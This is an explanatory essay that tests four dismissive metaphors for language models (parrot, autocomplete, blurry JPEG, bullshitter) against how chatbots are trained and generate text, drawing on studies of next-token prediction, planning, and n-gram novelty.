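# Parrot, Autocomplete, Blurry JPEG, Bullshitter: Dismissive Images of Language Models and How Well They Hold

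## What the four images say and how a chatbot works

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a computer program that answers written questions and requests in ordinary language. Its core is a language model, a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Critics have explained these systems to the public with several comparisons, four of which have lasted. These four liken a chatbot to a parrot that repeats patterns of words, autocomplete "on steroids", a blurry JPEG of the web (a JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding detail), or a bullshitter with no concern for the truth. Each is a dismissive image, meaning a metaphor that likens a language model to something simpler or less capable than the model appears to be.

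*Language Models*, a guide for general readers by Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), mentions other metaphors alongside the JPEG: bureaucracies, markets and demons. The four dismissive images deserve separate treatment because each is also a claim about how a model produces its output, and researchers can check such claims.

### Where the images come from

The autocomplete comparison goes back at least to 2019. In February of that year, the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI (2019) wrote in *Better language models and their implications* that it had trained the model "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. That October, the journalist John Seabrook (2019), in *The Next Word*, introduced GPT-2 to readers of The New Yorker as "a kind of supercharged version of Smart Compose". Smart Compose is a Gmail feature that suggests an ending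 to the sentence a user is typing, which the user can accept by pressing Tab. It draws on patterns in a year's worth of e-mails and takes the day into account, so it is more likely to suggest "good weekend" after "Have a" on a Friday than on a Tuesday.

The origins of "autocomplete on steroids" and "glorified autocomplete" are unknown. "Spicy autocomplete" was in use by 2023, when a blogger published *GPT3 is Just Spicy Autocomplete*. The blogger says in the second paragraph that the post will not try to convince anyone. This is fairly typical, since people use the phrase as a verdict and seldom argue for it.

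The parrot, by contrast, came with an argument. In March 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues presented *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a conference paper on the risks of ever larger language models. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes at the end of a passage arguing that people who meet fluent text automatically imagine a writer with beliefs and intentions, and so find meaning in it whether or not anyone put it there. According to the paper, a language model works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by probability. Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* dates the English word "parrot" to the 16th century and notes that people soon applied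 it to anyone who repeats words without understanding them. Garson O'Toole (2022), in *Phrase*, a post to a mailing list on American English, credits Bender with coining "stochastic parrot" and proposes it as the most interesting phrase of 2021.

The parrot image rests on a literal claim, which critics often shorten to "mere statistics", that the model holds only numerical information about which pieces of text go together. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which one of the 2021 paper's authors explains that training attaches to each piece of text "numeric information about the sequences it tends to occur in". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives a more general account of statistical methods: they extract patterns from training data and use them to produce outputs for inputs that were not in the data. A program that fits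 a line to past house prices is statistical in this sense, and it will estimate a price for a house that nobody has yet sold. The dismissal in "mere statistics" therefore comes mostly from the word "mere", because calling a method statistical leaves open how far its output can go beyond the data.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang introduced the third image on 9 February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, Chiang (2023) compared the model to lossy compression, which saves space by discarding detail, so only an approximation of the original can be recovered. He conceded that the comparison might sound "dismissive", or at least deflating, but defended it as a way to correct the habit of treating chatbots as people.

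The bullshitter image is older than ChatGPT. In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis reviewed GPT-3 for MIT Technology Review and called it "a fluent spouter of bullshit" (Marcus and Davis 2020, *GPT-3, Bloviator*). Dale (2020), in *GPT-3*, quoted the line a few months later and supported it by arguing that the model is "untethered to the truth", because only a lucky alignment of textual statistics makes it lean towards true statements. The word reached a much larger public in December 2022, when the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the newly released ChatGPT a bullshit generator. In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater defended the claim as a thesis, using "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

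### How a chatbot produces an answer

Serrano and colleagues ask readers to distinguish a language model from the products that companies build on it. All four images describe the model, but people who use ChatGPT or a similar service are using a product, and there are several steps between the model and that product.

The software first cuts text into tokens, the units a model takes in and puts out. Each token is a word or part of a word, and the software represents it by a number. A common word such as "house" is usually a single token, while a rare surname may be split into four or five.

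The model then goes through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, and at each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the network responds, so that the right token would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this for billions of tokens or more. According to Dale, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and about 10 billion tokens of training text, while GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 499 billion tokens.

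Two misunderstandings about how chatbots work are common. One is that "pre-training" means preparing data before training starts, when it is in fact the bulk of the training. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) recounts that lawyers took the term this way at a July 2023 workshop with computer scientists. The other misunderstanding is that a model looks things up in the text it learned from. The model has no direct access to that text when it answers, and anything it retains from the text is stored in its parameters.

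Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Bender, Gebru and colleagues print an example from a study of extremism by McGuffie and Newhouse, who gave GPT-3 the opening of a text about a Russian mercenary group. The model continued it in question-and-answer form. One answer names Dmitry Utkin as the leader of the Wagner group and describes him as a former special-forces officer, a battalion commander in several wars, an adviser to the head of Chechnya and a member of the Russian parliament since 2016. Utkin had been a special-forces officer but never sat in parliament, yet the false claim reads as fluently as the true one.

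Post-training turns the base model into something that answers requests. OpenAI, for instance, adapted GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. During post-training, the developer rewards whole answers. Sometimes people compare two answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more probable. Sometimes a program checks the answer, for example whether the final number in a calculation is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests. Training with such checks can reinforce a correct solution that appears in no training text. Seabrook in 2019, Marcus and Davis in 2020, and Bender, Gebru and colleagues in 2021 were all writing about models that had gone through little or no training of this kind. A description that suited GPT-3 in 2020 may or may not suit a chatbot of 2026 as well, and we can't tell which from its age alone.

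When a user sends a question, the model processes the whole conversation so far and gives a probability to every possible next token. A procedure called decoding then picks one. It may take the most probable token each time, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same question can get different answers. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. Many recent chatbots use the same procedure to generate a long stretch of working before the answer that the user sees. Post-training changes which tokens are probable, but the model still produces its output one token at a time, so even a chatbot with a great deal of post-training looks like autocomplete from the outside.

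Deployed systems add tools. The model can write a request in a fixed format, such as a search query or a few lines of code. The surrounding software runs the search or the code and inserts the result into the conversation, and the model continues from there. An answer about this morning's news can therefore draw on a page published after training ended, and a calculation can come from an ordinary calculator program. None of the four images obviously accounts for this, since in all of them the output comes from training text or from the model's habits of speech.

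Bender, Gebru and colleagues anticipated part of this point. In a footnote, they consider language models inside larger systems that steer the output towards a style or topic, and they deny that such steering amounts to an intention to communicate. They suggest asking instead whether the system, or the organization that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the output. It is reasonable to ask this of a company, but accountability is separate from how the text is produced, since a system could use sources well even if nobody took responsibility for its answers.

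### What a metaphor carries over

A metaphor explains an unfamiliar thing through a familiar one. Someone who calls a language model a parrot means only that it repeats without understanding. But listeners also know that parrots have a small repertoire, cannot write a working program, and are harmless, and they can easily assume the same of the model. The 2021 paper argues for none of these further similarities, and it is largely about harms.

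Cooper and colleagues describe a case where this happened with a technical term. Researchers say that a model "memorizes" when it can reproduce passages of its training data, and they have precise measures of this. People outside the field extended the word to image generators that imitate an artist's style, which those measures do not cover. People also memorize deliberately, as when an actor learns a script, whereas training treats the passages a model ends up memorizing no differently from the others. Cooper and colleagues still think imperfect metaphors are worth having, because working out where one fails can clarify what it was meant to explain. They credit the parrot metaphor with identifying a real problem, models that simply output their most frequent training data, but also report the critics' complaint that it undervalues what the best models can do. In an interview article about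 the parrot, Bender, Costello and colleagues discuss how careless metaphors, especially humanizing ones, can hide harms.

The other images also carry extra assumptions. Autocomplete suggests a few words at a time to a person who accepts or rejects them, but a system that works through a long task alone has no such person. A blurry picture implies that a sharp original exists and would be better to consult. "Bullshitter" is the oddest because it describes a kind of person. Calling a program indifferent to truth compares it with someone who could have cared. Dale thought even the milder remark that GPT-3 "makes mistakes" assumes an intent that the model lacks.

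The table sets out what each image implies if one takes it at its word.

| Image | Where the output comes from | Whether it can be new | How it relates to truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parrot | Word sequences from the training data, joined by probability | New combinations of old pieces | No connection, since the model makes no reference to meaning |
| Autocomplete | A guess at the likely next word, repeated | Yes, within what people tend to write | True when the likely wording happens to be true |
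| Blurry JPEG | An approximate copy of the web's text | New wording for old content, plus fabricated filler | Right where detail survived, wrong where it was lost |
| Bullshitter | A tendency to produce whatever sounds convincing | Left open | Indifferent, so true and false statements arise in the same way |

The four images conflict, so evidence that supports one can count against another, though people often use them interchangeably. Real parrots repeat what they have heard, so a reader might expect a stochastic parrot to reproduce training text word for word, and Bender, Gebru and colleagues do warn that people can extract personal information from a model. Chiang holds that you will never get an exact quotation. The JPEG also implies much more accuracy than the parrot does, since a blurry photograph of a house still shows most of the house correctly.

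Testing an image requires knowing what its user claims is happening when a model produces text, what should follow if the claim is correct, and what researchers have observed. The accounts make different predictions about the false line on Utkin's seat in parliament. If the model stitched the line together, its pieces should appear in the training data, perhaps in biographies of other Russian officials. If the line is a compression artifact, such errors should be rarer for people who are written about extensively on the web. If it is bullshit, nothing in the model's internal activity or probabilities should distinguish it from the true sentence about the special forces. A single example is not enough to decide between these accounts, but experimenters can check each prediction across thousands of cases.

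Autocomplete is harder to test. Taken literally, it correctly describes the form of the output, since a chatbot does produce one token after another, and no experiment will show otherwise. It becomes testable only when someone adds a limit, such as that a system working this way cannot plan ahead or solve an unfamiliar problem. Chiang was more forthcoming than most people who use these images. He said in advance that the blurry JPEG comparison would no longer hold if models produced text as good as the text they learned from, good enough to train new models on.

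## Autocomplete: what predicting the next word involves

The biologist Carl Bergstrom and the information scientist Jevin West make the autocomplete comparison about as well as anyone in *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, a lesson from their online course on chatbots. They ask readers to finish a sentence about a horse and a cow that have eaten their fill of grass and "returned home to the". Most people say "barn", and so does ChatGPT. Bergstrom and West say language models basically do this, and that the principle is similar to a phone's autocomplete, though the models are vastly more powerful. Whether the comparison helps depends on how the model predicts the next word.

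### One prediction step

The probabilities that a model gives to the possible next tokens start out as scores, one for every token in its vocabulary. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, gives the size of the vocabulary as 50,257 tokens for GPT-2 and more than 200,000 for some current models. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities, which are all positive and add up to 1:

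probability of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1.

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Loss if this token comes next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| barn | 2.0 | 7.39 | 66% | 0.42 |
| farm | 1.0 | 2.72 | 24% | 1.42 |
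| house | 0.1 | 1.11 | 10% | 2.32 |

Decoding then draws one token, which will be "barn" about two times in three, and the process repeats. Developers can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, which divides every score before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores and raises the probability of "barn" to 86%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the highest-scoring token approaches 100%.

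At ordinary settings, a language model almost never produces the most likely text, although the word "autocomplete" suggests that it does. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains why with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most likely run of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but this comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Similarly, a long text drawn token by token will contain many tokens that were not the most likely at their position. Pietsch adds that such text is usually more interesting and more human-like than text made only of the most likely tokens.

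The last column of the table belongs to pretraining. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a passage of n tokens, the training program averages over positions:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

If the next word in the text were "farm", the loss would be 1.42. The program would then adjust the parameters to raise the score of "farm" and lower the other two. It would lower the score of "barn" the most, because "barn" had the highest probability.

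The loss depends only on the probability that the model gave the right token, not on how the model computed it, so training favors any computation that raises that probability. Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. The newsletter post AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which doctors write up patients who have a new disease that nobody understands. A doctor only has to record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. Someone who has to predict "fever" from the first half of the note needs something like a theory of the disease. The abilities of the people who wrote the training text therefore set no obvious ceiling on what a predictor might learn. This argument is about the training task, and it doesn't establish that any particular model has found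 the theory rather than a simple association between coughs and fevers.

### The phone keyboard

The simplest predictive keyboards count which words followed each short sequence of words in their data. A keyboard that uses only the last three words, "home to the", might suggest "family" or "office". The words that suggest a barn come earlier, with "cow" five words before the gap, "horse" eight and "grass" ten.

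A language model can use all of these words. A mechanism called attention moves information between positions in the text, and the model applies it through many layers before producing any scores. The philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) base much of their argument in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* on this difference. They grant that a program that predicts each token from only the one before it might deserve to be called a mere next-token predictor, but they point out that it would be bad at answering questions or telling stories.

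Some newer phone keyboards run small neural networks, so the line between them and language models isn't sharp. But calling a language model "the same as your phone, only more powerful" can mislead, because people usually judge the phone by its suggestions, which don't show how the program produced them. One program may look up the next word in a table of counts, while another does a long computation on everything written so far.

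### What the image gets right

If autocomplete is a useful description, the likelihood of the wording should affect a model's accuracy even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. (Autoregression means producing each item in a sequence from the items before it.) Most of their 11 tasks have one right answer, which a simple procedure will give. One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51% of the messages right when the answer was a probable English sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When the task was to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. When it had to swap each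 "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, its accuracy was 83% for probable answers and 2% for improbable ones.

GPT-4's mistakes also suggest this. In one coded message, some names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". In another case, with a less common cipher, the right answer was a sentence about a university professor, but GPT-4 produced "To be or not to be".

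Performance also depended on how common the task was. Rot-13 is popular on internet forums, where people use it to hide spoilers, while a shift of 12 is rare, though anyone who can undo one can undo the other. McCoy and colleagues tried all 25 possible shifts and found that GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three most common (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% on every other.

They explain the pattern with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to the product of two factors:

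P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

With a cipher, only one message could have produced the coded text, so the first factor should be enough to identify it. But a model's estimate of that factor is noisy and leaves several candidates. The choice among them then depends on the second factor, how common each sentence is in general. The model picks "changed" over "chanted" because the coded words differ by only one letter and people write "names were changed" far more often.

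McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable answers are harder for these models, not that the models can't produce them. They asked most questions without prompting the model to work step by step. They also note that any system that models the distribution of text would probably show the same sensitivity to probability, so the effect isn't specific to next-word prediction.

The group then tested o1, an OpenAI model given additional training to write out long reasoning before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 did much better overall but was still sensitive to probability. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed, but it reopened on harder versions of the tasks. For example, when every word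 in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words (100% and 99.9%), but it used far more tokens for the second letters, the rarer task.

All of these models are old now. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the same tasks on the leading models of 2025 or 2026, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) still illustrates the effect with GPT-4's cipher scores. Two related results give some idea of what a rerun would find. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave models from the open Qwen-3 family sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and checked whether they continued with "a" or "an". The right choice is "an", because the next word is "accountant", but "a" is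 much more common in English. The two smallest models always chose "a". The model with 14 billion parameters got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, so in this family the bias toward the more common word weakens with size.

The other result comes from a letter-counting test. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) ran the test on six models, first with reasoning switched off and then with it set high. Accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3%. On one item, GPT-5.4 was wrong in all 100 attempts without reasoning and right in all 100 with it. The test didn't vary how probable the right answers were, so it doesn't measure the embers effect, but it does suggest that a current reasoning model would score close to 100% on many of the original tasks, whatever the wording of the answer. Any remaining effect would be easier to find in harder items, or in the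 number of reasoning tokens, as it was with o1's acronyms.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

People who compare language models to autocomplete often add that a system producing one word at a time can't plan ahead. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expected to confirm this when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers guessed that the model wrote without much forethought until the end of the line and only then looked for a rhyme.

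The work belongs to interpretability, which studies a model's internal activity to find out how it computes its output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for part of the network. The substitute is made of features, units that each tend to become active for one recognizable concept, such as a particular word or a type of rhyme. The researchers traced which features led to the final word, then altered those features in the original model to see if the output changed as the trace implied.

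The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected the feature for "green" from another poem, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The injection worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line on the injected word in 70% of cases. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that suppressing the feature for rhymes with "it" gave a line ending in "jaguar". The "rabbit" feature also helped produce the word "like" earlier in the line, which sets up the comparison to a rabbit.

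Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tools missed the rest or because the model doesn't always plan. The tools gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They offer their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, without saying how common it is, and that proof is enough to refute the claim that a next-token system can't plan.

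A later study of three families of open models, Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?* (2026), found much less planning. In the largest models of each family, a simple classifier could read information about the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. To test whether the models used that information, Ma and Rui replaced the activity with activity from a poem that called for a different rhyme. This switched Gemma-3-27B's output to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, but it had almost no effect on any other model, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The other models went back to the rhyme word at the end of the first line while they were writing the second, which is fairly close to what the Anthropic team had expected of Claude.

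Hanna and Ameisen found that even the larger Qwen-3 models seldom plan far ahead in couplets, though they do plan over shorter distances. In the "accountant" sentence, features for the upcoming noun are active before the article, and switching them off makes the model worse at choosing "an". Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, the same poem task as Claude and found that it improvised. On programming problems, it planned in some cases and improvised in other, very similar ones. Planning ahead therefore varies with the model and the task, and none of these experiments covered the largest models of 2026.

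### Counting characters to place a line break

The second Anthropic study concerns a task that is more obviously next-token prediction than writing a poem. Much of the text in pretraining data, such as old e-mails and court rulings, has a fixed line width. To predict such text well, a model has to predict where the lines end, but it receives only a list of token numbers, not an image of the page.

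If the Gettysburg Address is wrapped at 40 characters, the first line is "Four score and seven years ago our", which has 34. Adding a space and the next word, "fathers", would make 42, so the line has to break. To predict such breaks, a model must track the length of the current line, infer the permitted width from earlier lines, calculate the remaining space, and compare it with the length of a word that hasn't appeared yet.

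Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They gave it prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line it placed the breaks correctly with high probability. They found features in the model for the number of characters so far, the line width, and the distance to the edge. The model represents the character count as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions. To compare the count with the width, it rotates one such curve relative to another so that the two line up when the edge is near. It then combines the remaining room with features for the word it would otherwise write next, to determine whether that word fits.

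The researchers also intervened here: in a text whose current line stood at 42 characters, they replaced the model's internal count with the counts for other lengths, and this changed whether it broke the line. Removing the six dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open models, reports that size alone doesn't determine how well a model does this task.

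The model is still predicting the next token here, and the study concerns how it does so. A table of which tokens tend to follow which would be little use, because the same word can come before a line break in one text and in the middle of a line in another. Scott Alexander uses the study in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* to argue that prediction describes how training shaped the system. A later section discusses that argument.

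### When there is no next word to match

The evidence so far concerns how a model predicts. After post-training it becomes less clear that "prediction" is the right word at all.

When OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in January 2022, it published an example comparing the model with GPT-3. The prompt was to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, a base model, continued with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang. This is a reasonable prediction, because a line like that on a web page may well come from a list of exercises. InstructGPT answered that people went to the moon and took pictures of what they saw. Both models produce tokens in the same way, but "autocomplete" describes GPT-3's response well and InstructGPT's poorly.

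Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) compares its objective with that of pretraining. In pretraining, each position has a loss, measured against a token that already exists. In the reinforcement learning the paper studies, the whole sequence gets one reward, and the aim is to maximize the average reward over answers the model itself generates.

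Suppose a model writes eight answers to a math problem, and a checking program gives a reward of 1 to the three correct answers and 0 to the other five. In a common version of the method, the training program compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other seven. It then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers the probability of the tokens in the wrong ones, without checking what a human author wrote next.

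A defender of the autocomplete image can fairly reply that one of the simpler methods discards the wrong answers and trains on the right ones with the ordinary next-token loss, so the arithmetic of the update is the same as in pretraining. But the model now generates the text, and only correct answers are kept. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train prediction itself. The model reasons before it guesses how an existing text continues, and it earns a reward only if the guess matches.

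The meaning of the probabilities changes as well. After pretraining, 66% for "barn" is an estimate that someone could check against how often people write "barn" in such sentences. After reinforcement learning, it is the model's probability of writing "barn", and there is no body of text to check it against. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses the field's standard terms, calling the model a "policy" and each token an "action", which fit better than "prediction". *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning led the model to put more and more of its probability on a few ways of beginning an answer, and its answers became more alike. A forecaster of human writing should spread its probability more widely, since people begin their answers in many different ways.

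Grzankowski and colleagues make the general point with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers redesigned it for children, with colors and molds. WD-40 was designed to displace water and, in their view, remains a water displacer even though people use it as a lubricant, because nobody reworked it for that use. Developers do rework language models to answer questions, so by this reasoning a chatbot is like Play-Doh. Bergstrom and West come close to agreeing. They say that a pure text predictor couldn't simulate conversation so effectively, and that training on human feedback makes the difference. Later in the same lesson, however, they say that a model tries to guess what would have followed the question in its training data. That description fits GPT-3's response to the moon-landing prompt much better than InstructGPT's.

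Experiments can partly show how much of the base model's next-word prediction remains after further training. Nainani and Watts found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B already planned, and that training it to follow instructions refined this planning. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) compares a base model with its post-trained version on a task that takes many turns. When the conversation was laid out as plain text and the reasoning was removed from earlier turns, leaving only commands, both models mostly wrote commands without reasoning. The base model wrote fewer than 20 characters of reasoning in 82% of turns, and the post-trained model did so in 87%. When the earlier reasoning was left in, those figures fell to 16% and 13%. The post-trained model continued the pattern in front of it, just as the base model did. In the normal chat format, however, every turn contained reasoning. A chatbot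 can therefore behave very much like autocomplete outside the format it was trained for.

### What one token at a time limits

Through all of this the output still comes one token at a time, and people who favor the autocomplete image often fall back on that. The format excludes less than it seems to. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

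p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This is a rule of probability and holds for any source of text, including a novelist who plans the plot far ahead. Some set of next-token probabilities would produce each book the novelist might write, as often as the novelist would. So if a model can't write such a book, the problem is the probabilities it computes, not that it generates one token at a time.

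A standard model is limited to a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, because the text passes through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. A problem that needs more steps than the layers can carry out has to be spread over several tokens, which is probably why letter counting improved so much with reasoning. It is less clear what the written reasoning contributes. Quanta Magazine reports on a study, co-written by Weiyan Shi, in which removing half of the reasoning steps barely hurt performance. The text of the reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer, even when producing it helps.

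The other limit is that a model can't take back a token once it has written it. Some critics conclude that long outputs are bound to fail, an argument that the computer scientist Yann LeCun made popular. If each token has a probability e of being a fatal error, a text of T tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)ᵀ. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) calculates that the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens with an error rate of 1%, and about every 700 with 0.1%. At the lower rate, a program of 7,000 tokens would be correct about once in a thousand attempts.

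The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the error rate is the same at every position and that errors are independent. Neither assumption fits a system that can write "that's wrong" and redo the step, or run its program, read the error message and fix the bug. In mid-2026, AGI Friday judged that a week with the model Claude Fable 5 would produce more software than a week with a full-time junior developer. Software work on that scale takes many thousands of tokens and would be nearly impossible if the model couldn't correct its errors.

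## The parrot and "mere statistics": how far word patterns explain the output

The stochastic parrots paper claims that a language model stitches together sequences of words from its training text, and that it does so without any reference to meaning. Either claim could be true without the other, though people tend to accept or reject them together. Someone who speaks only in proverbs recombines old material and understands all of it. A program could also, in principle, write sentences unlike any in its data without having access to what they are about. The claim about recombination is easier to test because researchers can sometimes search the training text.

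### Counting word pairs

The most literal stochastic parrot is an n-gram model, a predictor that only counts which words followed which short word sequences in its data. (An n-gram is a sequence of n words or tokens.) A bigram model looks at one word and predicts the next. Suppose its entire training text is three sentences: "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "the dog sat". Counting gives these probabilities:

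| Previous word | cat | dog | sat | ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To get the probability of a sentence that starts with "the", the model multiplies the probabilities of each later word given the word before it. "The cat ran" gets 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. "The dog ran" gets 1/3 × 0 = 0, because "ran" never followed "dog" in the data. The model also gives 0 to the ungrammatical "the dog the".

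One way to repair such zeros is backoff, which uses a word's overall frequency when the pair never appears in the training text. But "the" makes up three of the nine words in this text and "ran" only one, so after "dog" the repaired model gives "the" three times the probability of "ran".

A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers and computes its scores from those numbers. Suppose "cat" is (1, 0) and "dog" is (1, 1), where the first number represents what the two words have in common and the second how they differ. Suppose also that the score for "sat" is 2 times the first number plus 0.5 times the second, and the score for "ran" is 2 times the first minus 0.5 times the second. After "cat", both verbs score 2, so each gets 50%. After "dog", "sat" scores 2.5 and "ran" scores 1.5, which softmax turns into 73% and 27%. "The dog ran" now has a probability of about 9%, although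 "dog ran" never appears in the data.

These numbers are invented. A network trained for long enough on only these three sentences would also push the probability of "ran" after "dog" towards zero. It has to learn that cats and dogs are similar from a larger text, in which both eat, sleep and go to the vet. Learning that similarity is a statistical process too, so "mere statistics" describes both models.

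### How much of the output counting can reproduce

Most of today's language models are transformers, networks built around the attention mechanism. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measures how closely counting rules can match a transformer's predictions. Nguyen trained a small transformer, with 160 million parameters, on simple children's stories written by GPT-4, then compared its predictions with those of 378 rules that use up to seven tokens of context. Each rule keeps some tokens, ignores others, and treats the rest as blanks that any word can fill. In one story, a girl named Roxy "loved to" do something. One rule finds every training sentence that starts with any single word followed by "loved to", and counts what comes next. The rule and the transformer both ranked "play" first, although the story continued with "climb".

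The best-fitting rule and the transformer had the same top choice for 78% of tokens, or 68% for a larger model trained on Wikipedia. But Nguyen picked the best-fitting rule separately for each token, after seeing the transformer's prediction. A single rule fixed in advance, which uses the longest stretch of context that occurs in the training data, agreed with the transformer only 56.7% of the time. Nguyen says the method describes the transformer's predictions but doesn't explain them, because it can't predict which of the 378 rules will fit next. Much of what needs explaining about the model may lie in what determines which rule fits.

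During training, the transformer's predictions first moved towards rules that use little context and later away from them, while they kept getting closer to rules that use six or seven tokens. Nguyen thinks leading models obviously go well beyond rules of this kind, for example when they write a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

Other researchers have measured how much of a model's output is new, meaning absent from its training text. In 2021, McCoy and colleagues did this with a set of tests called RAVEN. In text from small models trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages, 2–3% of bigrams were new, against 6% in human writing, while longer sequences were new more often than in human writing. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, found the reverse in Pythia-12B, a larger open model whose training text has 334 billion tokens.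 Compared with text that people wrote after the training data was collected, Pythia's output had more new bigrams (8% against 5%) and fewer new ten-token sequences (93% against 98%).

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten, and the training text contains at most 334 billion of them, so almost any ten tokens that someone writes afresh will be new. The gap of 5 percentage points between the model and people is therefore more informative than the percentages themselves. Merrill and colleagues found a lot of boilerplate in that gap, such as the opening of a software license that occurs about 45,000 times in the data. Larger models copied more than smaller ones, and models also copied more at low temperature settings. At 0.5, only 71% of ten-token sequences were new. Models do sometimes reproduce long passages word for word, which matters more for the blurry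 JPEG than for the parrot, but most of what they write at ordinary settings is not copied.

New text can still be bad. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in short pieces of fiction, half from The New Yorker and half by open models. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense by itself and fitted its context. The writers judged the most novel expressions, measured by n-gram count, not creative about 91% of the time. In the models' writing, but not in the human writing, more novel expressions were less likely to fit their context. In a small follow-up with five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the models' odds of producing a creative expression were about half those of human writers. GPT-5 wrote of someone who said the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a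 phrase that is presumably new.

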